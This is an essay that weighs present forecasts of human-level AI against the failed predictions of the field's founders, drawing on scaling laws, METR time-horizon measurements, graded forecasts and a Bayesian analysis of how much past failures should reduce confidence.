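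Much more money is at stake now. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said at an event described by Brown University (2026) that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on large language models reaching human-level intelligence, an expectation he called "complete BS". But doubters can have a financial interest too. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is pursuing a rival approach and had recently raised more than $1 billion. Such an interest is a good reason to check someone's claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

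A better test is to compare people who sell AI with people who don't. In Todd's scores, company leaders were the main group to expect too much, as one would expect from people with a product to sell. But what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18, so they were usually out by only a factor of three at most, while Simon was out by a factor of four on chess. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. People also have more reason to be honest about short deadlines, because customers will soon notice if a product is missing, whereas an executive who names a year in the 2030s may have retired by then.

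### Twenty years away

Some data support the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single median estimate.

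Over a third of the forecasters predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. An even spread of dates over the following 50 years would have put only a fifth in that range. Forecasts that had already failed clustered in the same range as those still open, which is the most worrying part of the result for anyone who trusts the later ones. Forecasters may favor a date about twenty years away because it is close enough to interest an audience but too far off for them to face awkward questions soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the more cynical theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

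They also compared experts with non-experts. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. This similarity counts against the experts, because people who know something about a date should agree with one another more than outsiders do. It doesn't show whether the experts were more accurate, which nobody could yet measure because most of the dates had not arrived.

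Muehlhauser's doubts about the sample apply here too. Contractors working with MIRI, which also created the website LessWrong, assembled the collection. Most of the interviews from 2011 and 2012 appeared on LessWrong, and the circle of 1990s futurists included one of MIRI's founders, so up to 41 of the 65 forecasts he examined came through channels close to the collectors. The interviewees were varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, but Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should infer much from patterns in these data. If some of the experts and non-experts had been reading the same websites, their similar dates would not be surprising.

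The pattern fits present forecasts badly. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Someone who always says "twenty years" has to push the date back a year every year, and Good pushed his back 16 years over an eight-year period. Many forecasters are now moving their dates earlier. A habit of choosing a comfortably distant date cannot explain that, although the forecasters may still be wrong for other reasons.

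### When experts judge well

Studies have found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task, according to Armstrong and colleagues, who reproduce the psychologist James Shanteau's list of good and bad conditions for it. Experts do better when they get feedback, when the task repeats, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they agree about what they are looking at. Forecasting the date of human-level AI meets almost none of these conditions. The only good condition on the list that it clearly meets is that people expect some errors.

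| Condition | The founders | Forecasters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Very little | On forecasts for the next months or years, but not on the final date |
| A repeated task | No | For tests and products, but not for human-level AI |
| A problem in separate parts | Simon named four milestones; most gave only a date | Common in detailed forecasts |
| Agreement among experts | No | No |

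Feedback matters most, and long-range forecasters get little of it. A chess player who misjudges a position usually finds out the same afternoon, but someone who makes twenty-year forecasts learns the results of two or perhaps three in a whole career, and by then will have forgotten much of the reasoning behind them. Someone making a forecast for 2045 today has as little feedback to learn from as Simon had when he made his for 1980.

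Forecasters can reduce the problem by also making short-range predictions, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend counting as evidence of a person's general skill. People now do this routinely and publish the scores. But skill in predicting one thing may not carry over to another. Samuel's predictions for 1984 were right about hardware and wrong about AI. A good record of predicting next year's test results is more relevant to human-level AI than a good record on hardware, but it still concerns a different question.

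### Early dates from people who want to slow down

Simon and Minsky were forecasting the success of a programme they promoted, whereas some of the earliest dates forecast today come from people who would like to stop the work they describe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, expects very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until researchers are much better at controlling and securing these systems. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him and does not run an AI company, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

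Such statements don't seem like sales talk, since a pause would cost the companies a great deal. But I. J. Good also warned that an ultraintelligent machine might be dangerous, and he still predicted its arrival much too early. Warnings also bring attention and donations, and someone who believes that even a small chance of disaster justifies alarm has a reason to stress the early end of the forecast range.

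Critics and companies may also agree because they read the same evidence and talk to the same people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle to changing society. Agreement that comes from shared sources is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups who reached the same date separately.

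Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, makes the opposite case, drawing on a mistake of his own. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and complained in print that worries about AI were distracting them. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes, "It is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He now gives much more weight to forecasts from people who took AI seriously then, and says that mainstream institutions, whose silence had reassured him, were worse at prediction.

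This is a fair argument for listening to them. It is weaker support for their dates, because in 2015 they shared a belief that AI might soon matter enormously but did not share a predicted year for human-level machines. It is also easier to choose the right group in hindsight. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a futurist movement whose speculations went badly wrong, and one of their mailing lists was a meeting place for the futurists in Muehlhauser's sample. The record of "the AI people" is startlingly good or rather mixed, depending on who is counted among them. Matthews also has a professional connection, since he works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

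### Mitchell on what success proves

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* that AI keeps going through cycles of confidence and disappointment because researchers repeat the same mistakes about intelligence, including the first-step fallacy.

Mitchell (2026) has since developed the point into an argument about measurement. In *Jagged Intelligence*, she describes AI systems as excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at others that look similar. In people, one skill is often a good guide to related skills, so an employer can learn something about a candidate from an exam. If machines lack this regularity, a high score is little evidence of ability outside the exam. She quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

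This is the most damaging similarity, because it links today's forecasters to the error Bar-Hillel described in 1960. The founders saw a machine prove theorems and inferred that a general ability had produced the proofs.

However, if a machine's skill at one task doesn't predict its skill at another, its failures are as hard to interpret as its successes. A model that fails a simple puzzle may still help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the failure is poor evidence that machines are far from doing harder work. Some philosophers and scientists go further. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) call the evidence that it does "clear". But most of the founders' forecasts require a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can, and a machine with the gaps Mitchell describes could not, so by that definition the question remains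 open.

Mitchell has not withdrawn her objection. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which would give both sides better evidence to debate than exam scores.

### Brooks's scorecards

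Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began graduate work in AI in 1976, used the field's long history as evidence. In 2018 he wrote in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that thousands of researchers had been working on human-level intelligence for 62 years, and added, "We are not at any sudden inflection point." In January of that year he had also published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050, and few forecasters on either side have made their predictions so easy to check.

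In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that after eight years his predictions have held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic". He had expected the next big thing in AI to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success for that forecast, though he admits he had no idea what the big thing would be.

In many of his predictions, Brooks says only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast is easy to get right, as is "more than 50 years" in Michie's poll. Brooks also has to decide what counts as fulfilling a prediction. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service looks very much like this, but Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, objects that remote staff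 sometimes tell the cars what to do. Someone who ignores the remote staff would say that he was years too pessimistic.

Brooks's record is strongest on robots in ordinary surroundings. He was right that no machine would soon be helping old people in and out of bed or carrying parcels from a van to the hall. This success matters for a forecast like Simon's, which included any work a man can do, but much less for one limited to intellectual work. His boldest predictions about minds are still unresolved. He expects no AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

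Brooks has shifted his emphasis, if not his conclusion. In his essay of 8 November, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026), he grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had "success after success". He now argues that they may stop producing advances, as every technology eventually does, and that nobody knows when. His example is steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly for about 200 years before inventors turned to other sources of power. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that one method will solve everything, but it gives no reason to expect the present method to stop before it reaches human level. Even a tenth of steam's run, about 20 years, would be more than enough time for most of today's forecasts.

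### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best-known recent critics of AI companies' claims, think that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. People often mistake this position for doubt about the technology, but Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July, "We're not AI skeptics" (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*).

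In 1960 Simon drew a similar distinction between what machines could do and what it would be economical to have them do. A view about what is economical cannot refute a forecast about what machines will be able to do. If human-level machines arrived in 2028 but took decades to spread through hospitals and law courts, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right, and so would the forecasters they criticise.

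Their main exception is AI that speeds up its own development. Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" something like this breaks the pattern. By November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they had made measuring self-improvement one of their research aims. Critics could object here, because slow institutions such as hospitals and courts would do little to delay the next model at a laboratory that uses AI to improve AI.

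Most tests of AI self-improvement use tasks whose results a computer can easily check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The founders of AI also had their successes on problems with clear rules and clear answers, so the resemblance is in the kind of evidence as well as in the people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment regularly with newer models, which will provide direct evidence of whether the gap persists, without relying on an analogy to the founders.

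## What empirical grounding is, then and now

The main reply to the argument from the founders' failures is that their forecasts lacked empirical grounding, while present ones have it. A forecast of human-level machines is well grounded to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It starts from a quantity that somebody has measured.
2. The measurements go back far enough to show a trend.
3. People have used the trend for shorter-range predictions and checked the results.
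4. Somebody has argued that a particular value of the quantity would mean human-level ability.

A forecast can do well on most of these and still be wrong. For example, a 1970 forecast that extrapolated growth in computer memory would have relied on a sound trend but given the wrong date for human-level machines.

### What the founders had to go on

In 1957 Simon cited a handful of working programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing" as evidence for his ten-year predictions, but he never measured that speed. The nearest thing to a measurement was the Logic Theorist's score of 38 theorems out of 52, and one score can't show a trend. A second score would have helped little, because the scale stopped at 52 and covered only elementary logic. Even a perfect score would have given Simon almost no evidence about when a computer would beat the best chess players.

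He hadn't checked any of his predictions either. He could have predicted how well a chess program would play at the end of 1958 and checked the result. Instead, his earliest deadline was 1967, and long before then he published his forecast that machines would be able to do any human job by 1980.

Simon's case was strongest on the link to human ability. He and Newell had a theory that people solve problems by heuristic search, and they compared their programs with records of people thinking aloud. If the theory was right, the programs already worked the way a mind does. But the theory was not quantitative, so nobody could use it to work out how many heuristics a program would need to run a company.

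Good's 1965 paper contains more numbers. He estimated that simulating all of a man's neurons would cost about 350 times as much as anyone would pay. This cost can be measured, and there is an argument linking it to human-level intelligence, since a good enough copy of a brain should be able to do what a brain does. Good gave no trend for the cost, but adding one would have made his forecast worse. If the price had fallen tenfold every five years, the rate Moravec later estimated for computing, the simulation would have become affordable in about 1978, more than 20 years before Good's date of 2000. Even at an affordable price, the simulation would have worked only if its builders knew how to connect the neurons.

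Minsky came close to describing a trend in 1961, when he said that the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two years before. At that rate, programs in 1967 would have been solving problems 1,000 times as difficult as those of 1961, but there was no scale of difficulty to check this against. He later estimated that a million pieces of knowledge would be enough for a very great intelligence. This was a definite target, but nobody counted how many pieces the programs of the day contained or how fast the number was growing.

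By 1967 Minsky could also have checked how other people's shorter forecasts had turned out. Gelernter's three-year forecast about number theory and two forecasts about reading machines had failed, and Simon's ten-year predictions were about to fail. Minsky still said he was "convinced" despite this poor record.

### Scaling laws

Present forecasters have far better measurements. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next word of a text. The loss fell smoothly as the models used more computation, and it followed a simple formula, known as a scaling law:

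loss ∝ (computation)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. A millionfold increase halves it. The formula holds only if the model and its training data grow along with the computation.

Developers have tested such laws by predicting the results of training runs before they finish. OpenAI accurately estimated the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. No founder of AI had a measured trend this regular or a successful prediction based on one.

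However, a scaling law reveals little about how loss relates to human ability. OpenAI acknowledged that some of GPT-4's abilities were hard to predict even though its loss was not. No value of the loss corresponds to human-level intelligence, either. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, so a model can have a lower loss than people do without matching their intelligence.

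### The length of task a model can do

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed a measure that is closer to work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, called it the 50 per cent time horizon: the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

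1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes an average of the successful attempts as the task's length.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Suppose a model succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks and 35 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks. On the kind of curve METR uses, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. So a model with a long horizon at 50 per cent can still fail often on much shorter tasks. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model takes, which is usually much less than a person needs.

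| Model | Year of release | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-3.5. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a doubling time of about four months for more recent models.

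Models have become too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

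*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human task times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, that would shift an extrapolated date by only about five months. The doubling time affects the date much more, but it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

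Doubling the horizon also may not always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, also a factor of ten, takes a much larger one. Some of the early growth in horizons took less progress than the chart suggests. Fithian also found that each doubling above 30 minutes, where recent models are, adds about the same difficulty, so this problem does not account for their gains.

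The trend could also slow. METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons up to 2025 much better than a straight line, but growth towards a ceiling looks exponential at first. In the standard S-shaped curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at 90 per cent of its original rate. If the ceiling were 160 hours, growth would hardly have slowed by the time a model reached a horizon of 16 hours, and nobody could detect the change with measurements as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing. This is a fair reason to extrapolate for another year or two, but a weak one for extrapolating much further.

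### How recent forecasts have scored

Today's forecasters publish predictions about the next year or two and then grade them. In August 2021, forecasters recruited for the statistician Jacob Steinhardt predicted that by the following June the best model would score about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model scored 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

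Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, scored a survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest:

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
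| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The respondents had signed up through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were not a typical group. One would expect such people to overestimate how fast AI companies would grow, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. (The survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old, which explains part of the error.)

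The clearest recent case of a forecast that ran too fast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They revised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July. At that pace, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. The scenario erred in the same direction as Simon, but by much less than his factor of four on chess.

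Most other forecasting errors in 2026 were underestimates. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for one company was much higher.

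These scores meet the condition of checked predictions far better than anything the founders had, but they don't show that the same people can predict when human-level machines will arrive. In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected them later. People can agree on next year's scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

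### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The forecasts with the shortest timelines now depend on evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

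The public evidence for this is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

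When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to tests than competitors' models. If AI caused four-fifths of the extra speed, an overall factor of 1.9 implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). An overall factor of 1.4 implies only 1.3 times, the top of the range Greenblatt expected.

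Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent, for example, because METR's reasons for it are not public. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and technologist Ramez Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. In 1957 Simon also asked his audience to accept strong claims without detailed evidence, though he did cite programs that other researchers could study.

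Readers have some reason to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. It also disagreed with the company publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But the hidden evidence may not be stronger than the published part, since METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

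### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's figures and forecast when AI would reach two milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI with the best human team in the world. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The other is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is well above most definitions of human-level machine intelligence. They give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

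They reached the date for the AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

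The methods share sources, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them most. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

The report also surprised them. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent under even the most aggressive of their models. They concluded that their model had been too slow and have begun looking for the fault. The measurement may also have been wrong, and a result this unexpected is a reason to check both.

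Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar view by working out how much AI must be helping each researcher:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more computation. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and computation grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three.
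2. Researchers need computation for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple economic model, output is proportional to the square root of labour times computation. Without extra computation, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the figure might be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and each step depends on an assumed formula or proportion.

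The match with staff reports is weak support, because people judge their own speed badly. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. People who are that wrong about whether AI helps at all may also be wrong about a factor of twelve. METR has since found signs that newer models do speed programmers up, though it no longer considers the trial method reliable.

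### Do the tests measure the work?

METR does not present its time horizons as a measure of human-level intelligence. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a freelancer new to the project, who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of colleagues, customers and earlier decisions. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

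Its November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Kapoor and colleagues described this gap, and Kapoor welcomed the tests of judgement.

Naam supports the point with data from inside the companies. He estimates that on September's trend, the best models should have completed tasks of 26.7 hours 80 per cent of the time. By his calculation, that is 133 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models complete at that rate in its own research, and 177 times Google's figure, so the real horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on tests and on real work, the ratios are smaller but still 33 and 41.

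Part of the gap may come from the 80 per cent standard. If 15 per cent of requests in real work are impossible or hopelessly unclear, a model has to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, and it may be able to do so only on very short tasks. OpenAI's agents look better by a looser standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, though they fail 75 per cent of the time at one complex kind of programming. Naam's test figures are also estimates that he converted from a different index. Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, has not published comparable data.

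Shorter horizons on real work than on tests are less of a problem for short timelines than slower growth would be. A 12-minute horizon on real work will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about four and a half years if it doubles every four months, as horizons on tests do, but will take more than 13 years if it doubles only once a year. Naam argues that horizons on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the test trend implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the difference persists, it will be strong evidence against the earliest dates.

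### How long a task is long enough?

Even with a perfect measure of real work, forecasters would still need to set a threshold for success. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project once used METR's horizons to predict when AI would automate programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he required from three years to one earlier in the year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, but he could not have determined by measurement which figure was right.

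The next table shows how much this choice matters, assuming a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and steady growth from then on.

| Horizon required | Year reached, doubling every 4 months | Year reached, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year | 2028 | 2030 |
| Three working years | 2029 | 2031 |
| A 40-year career | 2030 | 2033 |

This is the best reply to the complaint that the threshold is a matter of judgement. With growth this fast, forecasters can disagree about the threshold by a factor of 480 and still be only three to five years apart on the date. Multiplying Minsky's estimate by ten, as he invited people to do, would have made a similarly small difference if anyone had shown that programs' knowledge was doubling every few months. But the dates in the table depend on the assumption that being able to do long, tidy programming tasks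 eventually amounts to being able to do everything else. If it doesn't, none of them is a forecast of human-level machines. The early researchers committed the first-step fallacy by making a similar assumption about chess and theorem proving.

Today's assumption is easier to defend, since METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels. Language models can also do a wide range of intellectual work, whereas the Logic Theorist could only prove theorems. Neither fact shows that the remaining abilities will arrive on the same schedule.

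AI researchers as a group have not settled the matter. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Taken together, they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave an even chance that all of them could be automated by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had not worked out what human-level ability requires. The survey is also three years old, and researchers may well give earlier dates now. Even so, the AI Digest respondents gave a median of 2030 when asked a question with the same definition about a year later.

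Over the next two years, some forecasts will test the link, because they concern real research and not only test scores. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company succeeded. The report defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was a rather easy test, because the definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed and the company judged the result itself. Its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is more demanding, as is the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. Outsiders could judge both by whether AI companies still need human researchers to choose the problems and decide which results to trust.

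## How much a failed forecast should lower confidence in a new one

Some people argue that present forecasts deserve less belief because the founders' forecasts failed, but this argument does not establish how much less. It usually mixes two inferences. The first is that experts once predicted machines that did not arrive, so a new prediction is weaker evidence. The second is that researchers have tried for 70 years without success, so the task is probably hard. Each inference requires a different calculation of how much to lower confidence.

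### What an announcement is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone puts the odds that human-level AI is near at 1 to 4, which is a 20 per cent chance. Leading experts then announce that it is near. If they would do so with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, the calculation is:

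1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.
2. The new odds are 9 to 4.
3. The new probability is 9 ÷ 13, or 69 per cent.

The same person then reads about Simon, Minsky and Good, and decides that experts often make such announcements when the predicted event is not near. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the likelihood ratio to 1.8. The odds become 1.8 to 4, a probability of 31 per cent.

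The early record therefore removes most of the announcement's value as evidence, but the announcement still raises belief from 20 to 31 per cent. If experts made the announcement equally often whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and belief would stay at 20 per cent. Belief could fall below that only if experts were more likely to announce human-level AI when it was far off than when it was near. The earlier failures alone are not enough to conclude that human-level AI isn't coming.

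The false-alarm rate is how often experts predict imminent human-level machines in periods when none is near, so it must also take in the years when few experts made such predictions. All seven of the founders' dated forecasts were wrong, but this doesn't make the rate 100 per cent, because any such forecast made in those periods was bound to be wrong. Muehlhauser got the impression that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems.

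The table shows how the choice affects the result, with the starting point held at 20 per cent and the probability for a true alarm held at 0.9.

| Basis for the false-alarm rate | Rate | Belief after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The first assumption above | 0.1 | 69% |
| Share of Michie's 1972 respondents who expected success within 20 years | 0.27 | 45% |
| Decades from 1956 to 2005 with prominent early dates from AI's leaders (two of five) | 0.4 | 36% |
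| The second assumption above | 0.5 | 31% |
| Experts always say it is near, whatever the truth | 0.9 | 20% |

The count of decades is crude and leaves out exceptions such as Moravec. There is no historical evidence for or against the 0.9, because nobody has yet seen how experts behave when human-level AI is near.

### When direct evidence replaces testimony

Direct evidence, such as a measured trend in what AI systems can do, also has a likelihood ratio. If that ratio is 5, the odds of 1.8 to 4 become 9 to 4, and confidence returns to 69 per cent. Fairly modest evidence can therefore offset the whole loss of confidence from the early record.

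This calculation assumes that the experts had some reason for their announcement besides the trend. If the trend was their only reason, someone who has already seen it learns nothing more from the announcement. That person should ignore the announcement and multiply the original odds by 5, which gives 5 to 4, or 56 per cent. The forecasters' reliability then makes no difference. Similarly, mathematicians did not need to trust Anthropic's record to accept its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they could run the proof through their own checkers.

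Evidence about AI timelines is rarely so easy to check. Most readers can't run METR's tests, and nobody outside Anthropic can examine the data it redacted. Even a reader with all the data would have to judge what a result implies about human-level ability.

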